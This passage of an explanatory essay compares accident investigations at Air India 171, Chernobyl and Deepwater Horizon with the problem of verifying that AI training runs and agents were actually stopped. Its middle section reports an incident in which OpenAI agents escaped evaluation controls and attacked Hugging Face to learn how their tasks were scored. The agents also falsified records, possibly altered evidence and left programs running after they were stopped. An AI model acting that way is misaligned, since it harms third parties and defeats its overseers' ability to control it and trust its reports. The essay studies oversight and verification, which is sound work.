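Investigators found both fuel switches in RUN, which matches the last recorded positions. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they also found the thrust levers near idle, although the recorder shows them set for takeoff until the impact. The crash or the fire presumably moved the levers. An investigator with only the wreckage might have wrongly concluded that the pilots had reduced power with the fuel on.

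The fuel switches are harder to move than the levers. *Indien* (2026), an article from the German aviation news site aero.de, explains that a pilot must lift each switch before moving it, and that brackets on both sides guard against knocks. But even if the crash did not disturb the switches, their position in the wreckage can't show what happened half a minute earlier. Investigators would also have found them in RUN if they had never moved and an electrical fault had sent a false CUTOFF signal for several seconds.

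On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he didn't. The preliminary report paraphrases this exchange without identifying the speakers or saying when it occurred. The first pilot may have seen a switch in the wrong position, or he may have seen only the engine readings fall and guessed the reason. The denial could be true, knowingly false, or an honest mistake by someone who had moved the switches without realizing it. The cutoff may have been unintentional, as Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) suggests from this exchange, but two paraphrased sentences can't establish that.

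Outsiders may never hear the cockpit recording. According to NDTV's *Draft Report On June 2025 Air India Crash Due In October* (2026), the AAIB told India's Supreme Court that the law absolutely prohibits giving such recordings to the public or any external committee. Mishra adds in *AAIB tells Supreme Court AI171 crash probe may conclude within six weeks* that India's 2025 rules bar the final report from disclosing the identities of those involved. The published report might therefore leave readers to infer who moved the switches, even if the investigators establish it.

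### Tests on another aircraft

According to the preliminary report, the FAA issued a bulletin in December 2018 after operators of Boeing 737s reported fuel switches installed with the locking feature disengaged. The 787's switches have a similar design. The FAA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition and only recommended inspections, which Air India did not carry out. The airline had replaced the module that houses the switches in 2019 and again in 2023, for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a defect in them since.

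In July 2026, news reports appeared to end this line of inquiry. India's government told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel switch's locking mechanism had found no abnormality. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) and *Indien* both reported this as a finding about the crashed aircraft.

The examined switch came from VT-ANX, not from VT-ANB, the aircraft that crashed. Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026) reports that the test followed a complaint from the pilot of a London–Bengaluru flight in February 2026. According to the Safety Matters Foundation, an Indian aviation safety group, the left switch had twice failed to stay locked in RUN during engine start. Rediff's *Boeing finds no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) also links the test to the February incident.

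An auditor can infer very little about the lock on VT-ANB from a sound lock on VT-ANX. The sound lock doesn't fully explain the February complaint either, since the manufacturer was still inspecting the complete module from that aircraft. An auditor can catch test results applied to the wrong aircraft by checking the registration or serial number on every test report.

### Press claims and the remaining explanations

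*Indien* also reports, citing unnamed sources, that US investigators believed early on that the captain had moved the switches deliberately. In July 2025 the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said he was very confident that the fuel control unit had no mechanical problem. His agency had advisers in the investigation, so he may have known more than the public did. But neither claim comes with data that an outsider could check, so they don't belong on the timeline.

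Some press reports contradict the AAIB's published facts. One Hindustan Times article states that investigators found the switches in the cutoff position, and another describes the landing gear as "retracting normally", although the gear lever was still in the DOWN position in the wreckage.

Speculation can also damage evidence investigators have yet to collect. Mishra reports that the AAIB told the court that public talk of pilot error had made some witnesses reluctant to cooperate fully. The captain's father has asked the court for an independent investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026), he says AAIB officials implied during a visit to his home that his son had cut off the fuel.

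The public evidence rules out a fault confined to the recorder's own wiring as the cause of the crash. Such a fault could have produced a false CUTOFF entry, but it could not have slowed the engines. Any false signal must therefore have reached the fuel system too. A failure of both engines for some other reason also looks unlikely. Pilots may respond to such a failure by moving the switches to CUTOFF and back to RUN to restart the engines, but then the engines would have slowed before the switches changed. The preliminary report gives the opposite order, though outsiders haven't seen the underlying curves.

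Four explanations remain. A pilot may have moved the switches deliberately or by mistake. The switches may have moved without a pilot moving them because their locks were not engaged. An electrical fault may have produced the same signals and the same loss of fuel while the switches stayed in RUN. The last two are harder to believe unless the switches share a part or connection that failed, because something would have to affect both switches within about two seconds.

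The Federation of Indian Pilots wants investigators to examine the electrical explanation more closely. In a letter reported by Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, it asked the AAIB to review a January 2022 electrical fire on the same aircraft, including whether anyone had identified the underlying cause before the aircraft returned to service. The federation does not claim that the fire caused the crash. To test for a link, investigators would need to find a circuit that was damaged in the fire and could also affect both switches' signals.

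The AAIB has not published a finding on any of this. Its interim statement on the first anniversary of the crash reported significant progress but gave no details, according to Rediff's *AI171 crash* (2026). In July 2026 the AAIB expected a draft of the final report in October, and ETV Bharat's *Draft Final Probe Report Of AAIB In Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026) reports that the government promised to file it with the court in a sealed cover. On November 18, the government told the court that the investigation was almost over. At the end of November the final report was still unpublished and had no release date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

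### Chernobyl: the shutdown command and its reason

Nobody seriously disputes that an operator at Chernobyl gave the command to shut down the reactor, but there is disagreement about why. On April 26, 1986, the crew of the plant's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could power some of the cooling pumps while it slowed to a stop. The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. At 1:23:40, the plant's computer recorded a signal from the AZ-5 emergency shutdown button, which should have sent the control rods into the reactor core. About three seconds later, it recorded alarms that the reactor's power was too high and rising too fast, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

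INSAG-7, a 1992 report by a group of safety advisers to the IAEA, is the standard account of these recordings. It revises the group's earlier explanation of the Chernobyl accident and reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that had re-examined the data. The commission found nothing in the recorded power, pressures or water levels before 1:23:40 that called for an emergency shutdown, and it could not establish why anyone had pressed the button.

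The alarms were recorded three seconds after the command, so they can't have been the reason for it unless one of the entries was delayed by more than that. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, maintained that the crew pressed the button simply to shut down the reactor once the test was finished. The recordings fit his account but can't confirm it, because an operator could also have reacted to something worrying they saw or heard that the computer didn't store.

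The recorded signal is evidence only of the command. To learn how the control rods responded, an auditor can use an operator's control room log entry from about 1:24, which INSAG-7 includes in its chronology. The entry describes severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching their lower limit, so the rods evidently moved, but not far enough.

The rods were also slow. Each took 18 to 20 seconds to travel the full seven meters of the core, or about 0.4 meters a second, so when the alarms came it could have moved little more than a meter. That first meter was dangerous because each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing part, with a column of water under the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up before the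 absorbing part arrived.

INSAG-7 concluded that the shutdown command may well have made the decisive final contribution to the explosion of a reactor that was already very unstable. The equipment obeyed the command, at least at first, but this had the opposite of the intended effect. An auditor with a record of only the button press and the first second of rod movement would have concluded that the shutdown was working, because only the power measurements could show otherwise.

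The explosion had wrecked the core, so investigators could hardly test this conclusion against the rods. They relied on calculations of how the reactor would have behaved, which depend on assumptions about conditions in the core just before the button was pressed. The order of the command and the alarms is therefore better established than exactly how much the rods contributed to the accident.

### Deepwater Horizon: recovered parts and a missing date

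The Deepwater Horizon investigators had much of the equipment intact, but its control records were gone. On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later with the computers that logged commands to its blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed meant to close off the well in an emergency. The preventer's last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of bladed steel blocks meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole.

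The ram could have received a command in three ways. One was the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the ram and released the rig from the well. Christopher Pleasant, a crew member, pressed it a few minutes after the explosions. He later testified that his panel lights showed the sequence running, but the meters showed no flow of hydraulic fluid. The rig stayed attached. His testimony separates command from feedback as clearly as a good recorder would have, but it depends on one man's memory of an emergency.

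The second possibility was an automatic system, often called the deadman, which should have closed the ram once the explosions had cut the power, communications and hydraulic lines from the rig. Either of two control units on the preventer, the yellow pod and the blue pod, could trigger it using its own batteries. Finally, on the morning of April 22, an underwater robot cut a pin that held back another automatic trigger.

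Salvage crews raised the preventer in September 2010, and DNV, a Norwegian engineering firm, took it apart for the US government. DNV found that the ram had closed on the pipe but had neither cut it cleanly nor sealed the well. The pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades' reach. No surviving log could have shown the buckling. A position sensor on the ram might have recorded that it was nearly closed, and a pressure sensor that the well was still flowing, but neither would have detected the bent pipe.

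The parts did not show when the ram had closed, and the investigations gave different answers.

| Investigation | Most likely time of closing | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BP (2010), which had hired the rig | April 22 | The deadman probably failed because of a weak battery in the blue pod and a faulty valve in the yellow pod |
| Transocean (2011), which owned the rig | April 20 | The deadman worked, but the force of the flow had pushed the pipe out of position |
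| DNV (2011), for the US government | April 22 | The evidence best fitted the trigger released by the robot |
| US Chemical Safety Board (2014) | April 20 | Two faults in the yellow pod canceled each other out, so the deadman worked |

BP and Transocean both had a stake in the answer. Transocean was responsible for maintaining the preventer, so a dead battery and a faulty valve would have counted heavily against it and helped BP. But DNV and the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, had no such stake and still disagreed, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

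The Chemical Safety Board's argument depends on a coincidence of two faults. A valve in the yellow pod had two electric coils that were supposed to pull in the same direction, but someone had wired one backward. With both powered, they would have worked against each other and the valve would have stayed shut. The board concluded that a drained battery had probably left one coil without power, allowing the other to open the valve alone. A technician who replaced the battery and tested the pod would have found that it failed, although it might have worked on the night of the accident.

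Engineers first measured the batteries after the pods had spent days or weeks on the seabed, so a battery that was flat in May could still have had enough charge on April 20. Repairs and tests during the attempts to stop the leak had also changed parts of the preventer before DNV received it. Investigators therefore had to infer its earlier condition from equipment that other people had handled. Good custody records can help with that, but they can't undo the changes.

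DNV and the board also disagreed about why the pipe buckled. DNV thought the flow from the well had forced the pipe upward until it jammed against a closed valve higher in the stack and bent. The board thought a large difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the pipe could have bent it, even after the crew had closed other valves and stopped the flow around it. The board's explanation is more worrying for other rigs, because it means the same ram could fail even on a well that seemed to be under control.

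A simple mechanical counter on the ram could have settled when the ram moved. If the robot's camera had shown on April 21 that the count had already advanced, the ram must have moved before the robot cut the pin. A log with its own battery inside each pod would also have worked, since both pods survived.

### When no entry exists

When an auditor finds no record of an operation, as after the loss of the rig's logs, the likelihood that the operation never happened depends on how reliably the recorder captures operations and how likely the operation seemed before anyone looked at the log.

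If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the auditor starts with a 50 percent chance that the operation occurred. A missing entry lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the recorder captures 99 percent of operations and never makes a false entry. In 200 such cases, the operation would occur in 100. The recorder would miss one of those and correctly store nothing in the other 100 cases, so the operation would have occurred in one of the 101 cases without an entry.

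If the recorder captures only 80 percent of operations, it misses 20 of the 100. There are then 120 cases without an entry, and the operation occurred in 20 of them, or about 17 percent. In general, for a starting probability *p* and a capture rate *c*,

P(operation | no entry) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the chance that the operation occurred and the recorder missed it, and the denominator is that chance plus the chance that the operation did not occur.

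The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If credible witnesses and physical marks already make the operation 90 percent likely, a missing entry from the 99 percent recorder lowers that to about 8 percent. A missing entry from the 80 percent recorder lowers it only to 64 percent, so the auditor should still think the operation probably occurred.

The calculation also assumes that the recorder is as reliable in an emergency as on an ordinary day. An operator might measure the 99 percent capture rate over thousands of routine operations with the power on. But a fire that leads someone to press the emergency stop can also burn through the recorder's cable. If such failures disable the recorder in half of all emergencies, it captures only 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5 percent, of emergency stops. A missing entry then leaves a 34 percent chance that someone pressed the button, rather than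 the 1 percent calculated from the routine capture rate.

If the auditor knows that the recorder was not working at the time, the capture rate is zero and the formula returns the original 50 percent, so the missing entry carries no information. This applies to any command sent to the blowout preventer if its only record was lost when the rig sank.

If the same power failure stopped both recorders, a missing entry in the second log is no further evidence that the action did not happen. The auditor therefore needs to know why a recorder misses entries as well as how often, and heartbeat records can help with that.

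When Air India 171 crashed, its emergency locator transmitter, a radio beacon meant to help rescuers find a crashed aircraft, did not activate, according to the AAIB. The wreckage still showed that the aircraft had crashed. A hidden valve or a computer process may leave no such evidence, so an auditor could wrongly conclude from a missing signal that nothing happened.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

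The table covers counters, event logs, feedback signals and physical evidence. "Event log" here means a log of commands, without measurements of what followed. An auditor usually has to look for motive in other sources, such as voice recordings, written orders or testimony, and even these did not settle the motive at Chernobyl.

| Question | Counter | Event log | Feedback | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
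| Did it occur? | Yes, with the number of operations between two readings | Yes, if the command passed through the monitored circuit | Shows that something changed, but not that anyone commanded it | Often, if the operation left a mark or a changed part |
| When? | Only between two readings | Within the limits of the clock and sampling | Within the same limits, if time-stamped | Rarely; the shear ram's closing date stayed in dispute |
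| Who acted? | No, though shift readings can narrow it down | Sometimes the control station or mode, seldom the person | No | Rarely |
| Did the equipment respond? | Only if the moving part drives the counter | No | Yes, if the signal is independent of the command | Often, but the accident may have moved the part afterward |
| Did it have the intended effect? | No, unless it counts the result itself | No | Only if a sensor measures the process, such as flow or reactor power | Often, as with the uncut drill pipe |
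| Why did someone act? | No | No | No | Seldom more than a hint |

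## Recording commands that stop or restrict AI systems

The Deepwater Horizon rig's logs were lost, but investigators could still take the blowout preventer apart. A command to an AI system acts on software, which leaves far less physical evidence, so an auditor depends more heavily on logs. This matters for commands that halt a training run, in which thousands of chips gradually adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It also matters for commands that stop an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line, or that revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems.

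### What counts as feedback

Each of these commands goes through the same four events as a command to a valve or a brake.

| Event | Halting a training run | Stopping an agent | Revoking credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | An operator cancels the job | An operator or an automatic monitor ends the agent's session | An administrator cancels a key |
| Receipt | The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, accepts the request | The machine that hosts the agent accepts the request | The service that issued the key marks it as invalid |
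| Actuation | The job's programs end on every machine | The agent's program ends, along with any others it started | Every server that checks keys starts to refuse this one |
| Effect | The weights stop changing | The agent takes no further action anywhere | Nobody can get in with the key or with access gained through it |
| Useful feedback | Chip activity, measured by equipment outside the job's control | Logs of the services the agent was using | A refused test request, and the service's log of later attempts |

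A scheduler's "canceled" status can mislead operators, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did, because some schedulers display it as soon as they accept the request. A machine that has lost its network connection will keep running the job. The effect of stopping an agent is harder to measure because it is an absence of further actions. If an agent that used to make a request every minute makes none for an hour, that is good evidence that it has stopped, but it could also be waiting for a reply.

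An agent can keep its access to a service after an administrator cancels its key. Many services exchange a key for a temporary pass so they don't have to check the key at every request. If an agent gets a one-hour pass at 13:50 and the administrator cancels the key at 14:00, the agent may keep its access until 14:50. If the administrator tests the key at 14:05, the service will refuse it, and the administrator might wrongly conclude that the agent is locked out.

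*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators of agent incidents need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. It recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents retain this material and provide it on request. To check that a stop command worked, an auditor would also want logs from the services the agent used, because the agent's own log can end while a program it started is still running.

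Copies make it harder to define when an AI system has stopped. A large training run regularly saves the model's weights so that it can resume after a fault. Anyone with a saved copy, the training software and enough chips can continue the run elsewhere. Similarly, if an agent is stopped, another can use its notes to finish the work. A company may not know how many copies of a model exist, so a claim that the model has stopped should specify the copies, machines and period it covers.

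### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations and got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

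The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's planned remedies.

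The investigators started with about 80 transcripts of agents' sessions, which OpenAI had selected. The set grew to about 285, but a test showed that these covered only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators proposed a simple rule for choosing more, and OpenAI then supplied the transcripts of agents that a text search had linked to the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. An auditor who stopped after the first visit would have had a file that looked substantial but left out most of the events.

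Wijk and colleagues tested the larger set of transcripts by comparing it with a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random from the copy and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded from this and a separate estimate of lost activity that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. The test also couldn't detect agents that had only read the board or had communicated somewhere else.

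The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each session but no time stamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 of its transcript and 14:10 at step 260, they would place step 215, a quarter of the way between them, at 14:02:30. The method assumes that every step takes equally long, so a single command that ran for eight minutes would make the estimates inaccurate.

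To measure the error, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the neighboring ones. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so these tests reveal little about accuracy in the long stretches without any. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the investigators' estimates for those that had been estimated were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are good enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but they can't show which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

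About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. As far as the investigators could find, all of the falsifications were small, obvious tests.

### What they established and what they could not rule out

Despite these gaps, the investigators reconstructed the main sequence of events. They attributed about 95 percent of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. They also established how the agents had divided up the work, and that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated program would score their evaluation tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as instructed.

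The evidence for this account is strong because it doesn't come from the transcripts alone. The message board was a separate record, and most sampled messages matched an action in a transcript. Hugging Face also had its own records, and its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion.

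They could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification, or that agents had deleted messages from the board. They considered deletion unlikely because they saw attempts but no successes. But OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a week after the attack ended, and said that by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. For at least part of that week, the agents under investigation may have been able to alter the evidence against them. A daily digest of the board, sent to someone outside OpenAI, would have limited how much the agents could alter unnoticed.

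OpenAI itself had erased earlier messages without meaning to conceal anything. On July 6, while fixing a security flaw, it replaced the system agents had used to communicate, which deleted everything on the old message board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Copying the old system first would have preserved the messages.

Reading the records was also a weak point. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. The agents made several errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They saw no specific case of this but were not confident that they would have noticed one. An auditor who depends on a manufacturer's read-out software has a similar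 but less serious problem. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, although two models can make the same mistake.

### The agents that stopped at 01:30

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. This looks like an emergency stop, but Wijk and colleagues do not know what caused it. They thought an outside process had probably ended the sessions, because so many stopped together and they saw no agents discussing when their budgets would run out. They did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm that the agents had stopped mid-task.

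Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a record of a command but not of its effect, the investigators here knew that the agents had stopped but had no record of a command. Someone may have stopped the agents on purpose, an automatic limit may have taken effect, or a shared computer may have failed. A single log entry could have shown which of these happened if it gave the time, the person or program that issued the command, the agents it covered and the number of machines that confirmed it. If such an entry listed 900 agents and machines confirmed that 893 had stopped, someone would know to look for the other seven.

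Stopping an agent did not necessarily end its influence. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents also set up programs that could send information to the board after the agents had finished. A log that showed the end of every agent would not have shown these programs.

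The records of revoked credentials are clearer. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and several transcripts show refused requests. One agent told the board that a key now returned error 401, the standard web code for missing or invalid credentials. Another got error 503, which means a service is unavailable, and guessed that heavy traffic had overloaded it. An auditor should treat a 401 as better evidence of revocation than a 503, which can also result from an ordinary fault.

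After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials that allowed this access and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. An auditor who had only OpenAI's log of the request and a later test of the credentials would have credited the wrong company with the revocation and dated it too late.

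METR wants investigators of serious incidents to have more access than its staff had in this one. It asks that outsiders be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. In August the investigators interviewed OpenAI researchers and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and barred even its own researchers from using it. This is sensible containment, but it kept investigators from testing how the model would behave in a similar situation.

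### Hardware that could check a halt

Several researchers have proposed records that start in hardware instead of software, mostly with laws and treaties on large training runs in mind. The same devices could also provide feedback on a stop command. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It argues that they should aim for tamper evidence of the kind the IAEA relies on, because making a device impossible to tamper with is unrealistic.

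In one proposal, which Ansari attributes to Yonadav Shavit, the chip's built-in software saves the model's weights at intervals and computes a digest of each snapshot. The chip stores the digests or sends them to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors can then have a short stretch of training repeated to see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. If the digests from noon and 6 p.m. are identical, the weights in that chip's memory were the same at both times, which supports a claim that training had stopped. But a model's weights don't change while it answers questions or runs an agent, so identical digests are no evidence that an agent has stopped. Ansari places the method in the research stage. His main objection is that nobody has yet developed a provably secure and efficient way to check the snapshots. The check would also need a computer cluster that both sides trust.

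Network taps would record the data that chips send one another. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, so traffic should fall sharply when training halts. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND. Researchers still have to work out how to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. A job that fits on one chip might never send anything past the tap.

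A counter on the chip could record the number of calculations it performs, much as a sealed counter records emergency operations. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and its counter advances by 3.6 × 10¹⁶ in the hour after a halt. That equals 36 seconds of full-speed work, or 1 percent of the hour. The count would not show whether that work was housekeeping or a small agent running.

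Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters of this kind, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate processor that sits beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, and checks the chip's work against agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past work, provided nobody could open a large number of devices without detection. Guaranteeing that future work will follow the rules requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get around them.

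Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the processor into all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the approach was still in the research stage, and that nobody had published how much routing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip.

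### Attestation and expiring licenses

An agent's action log could also carry evidence of the software that produced it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an ordinary log to a logbook written by the crew, and proposes pairing it with something closer to a flight recorder, which someone other than the crew builds, seals and reads. The proposal uses attestation, in which a security chip stores digests of the software that a computer loads as it starts, ideally including the AI model. When the agent completes an action, the chip signs these digests together with a digest of the action's outcome and a fresh random number from the auditor. The auditor then compares the software digests with the expected ones.

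Sokolov tested the check in four cases. It accepted a correct record and flagged one in which he had changed the digest standing in for the model. It rejected an old signature sent in reply to a new random number, and a false outcome attached to a genuine signature. But he used a software imitation of a security chip and an invented action record, so the test shows that the steps work together, not that they would withstand an attack. His paper is a single-author preprint.

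Attestation would reveal that an operator had secretly swapped the model, but not that the expected software had written a false entry. If that software logs "agent stopped" as soon as it receives the command, the security chip will sign the entry even if the agent is still running. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Ansari, current versions of the technology on AI chips don't support jobs that run on several chips at once, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

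A different approach would remove the need for a stop command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that includes licenses for chips and built-in limits on the number of calculations. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip falls back to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. A regulator would start a halt by not renewing the license, just as cutting the current to a pilot valve lets a spring close the main valve.

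The regulator's list of licenses would then set an upper limit on the work the chips could have done, as long as nobody had tampered with the chips. This would be valuable to an auditor because the operator doesn't hold the list. Ansari rates remote disabling as a research project technically and as speculative politically, since few countries would let a foreign authority switch off their chips.

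Until such hardware exists, the most practical option is to send an inspector. Ansari rates on-site inspections as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Finding the racks switched off is better evidence of a halt than most of these devices could give, but it only covers that building on that day.

### What a fall in power can show

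Data centers already have power meters, which Ansari rates as ready for coarse detection. Suppose a site has 1,000 AI chips that each draw 0.7 kilowatts at full load and 0.1 when idle, and that cooling and other equipment draw another 200 kilowatts. The site draws 900 kilowatts during a training run that uses every chip, and would draw 300 if all the chips were idle. The company announces that it has halted the run, but the meter falls only to 420 kilowatts, which is 120 more than the site would draw with every chip idle.

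The 420-kilowatt reading supports the announcement, because a run that needs all 1,000 chips at full load cannot continue at the same pace on so little power. But the reading is 120 kilowatts above idle. Each fully loaded chip adds 0.6 kilowatts, so the difference corresponds to 200 fully loaded chips. The meter would give the same reading whether those chips were answering customers' questions, simulating the climate, training another model or continuing the supposedly halted run at about a fifth of its former speed.

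Power meters are even less useful for checking that an agent has stopped. If the power used for cooling varies by 10 kilowatts with the weather, that variation can mask the power used by 16 busy chips, and an agent may need fewer than that.

Shorter-term patterns in the power draw may help identify the work, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods mistake other work for training. Baker and colleagues would therefore use power readings only to estimate the total amount of computing. To check the company's description of its work, they would have a trusted cluster repeat some of it.

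### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on August 26 that OpenAI was still pausing some work and delaying its Astra model. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

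These accounts rely on the companies' own statements. The METR and Redwood investigation can't confirm them, because the period it covered ended on July 13 and OpenAI's remedies were out of scope. Anybody can see that a company has delayed a product, but a delay is equally consistent with paused or continued training, since a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released.

The announcements also covered only part of each company's work. If OpenAI paused one kind of training and used the freed chips to serve customers, the power draw of its data centers may hardly have changed. An outsider therefore could not use a steady power reading to disprove the announcement, or a drop to identify which job had stopped.

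A company could give an outside party a digest of the paused model's weights at the start of the pause, and the outside party could check the weights against it at the end. This would take little work but would be easy to get around, because the company could keep the old weights for the check and continue training on a copy. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger method called compute accounting, in which a data center lists what its chips did and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

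Suppose a company with 10,000 chips announces that it has paused a run for 14 days. Its chips could provide 3.36 million chip-hours in that time. If auditors can verify that 3.2 million of those went to other work, 160,000 are left. If the run had been using 100,000 chip-hours a day, it could have advanced by at most 1.6 days' worth on those chips. This puts an upper limit on the run's progress, though it doesn't prove that the run stopped. The limit holds only if the company has declared all its chips, including any that it rents.

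### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many of those used to screen job applicants or manage critical infrastructure. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help companies monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 generally require companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

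Article 14 calls for a way to interrupt a system, through a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 12 does not specifically require a log of when someone pressed the button or a measurement showing that the system stopped, though a regulator could reasonably treat an emergency stop as an event relevant to risk. Article 12 also doesn't require tamper evidence, so a company might comply with an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit.

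The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on July 27. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws already cover.

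Even then, Article 12 will probably not cover a training pause or an internal evaluation like OpenAI's, since the act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. According to Ansari, the act's separate rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations include requirements to assess risks and report serious incidents.

### Where the comparison with machinery holds and fails

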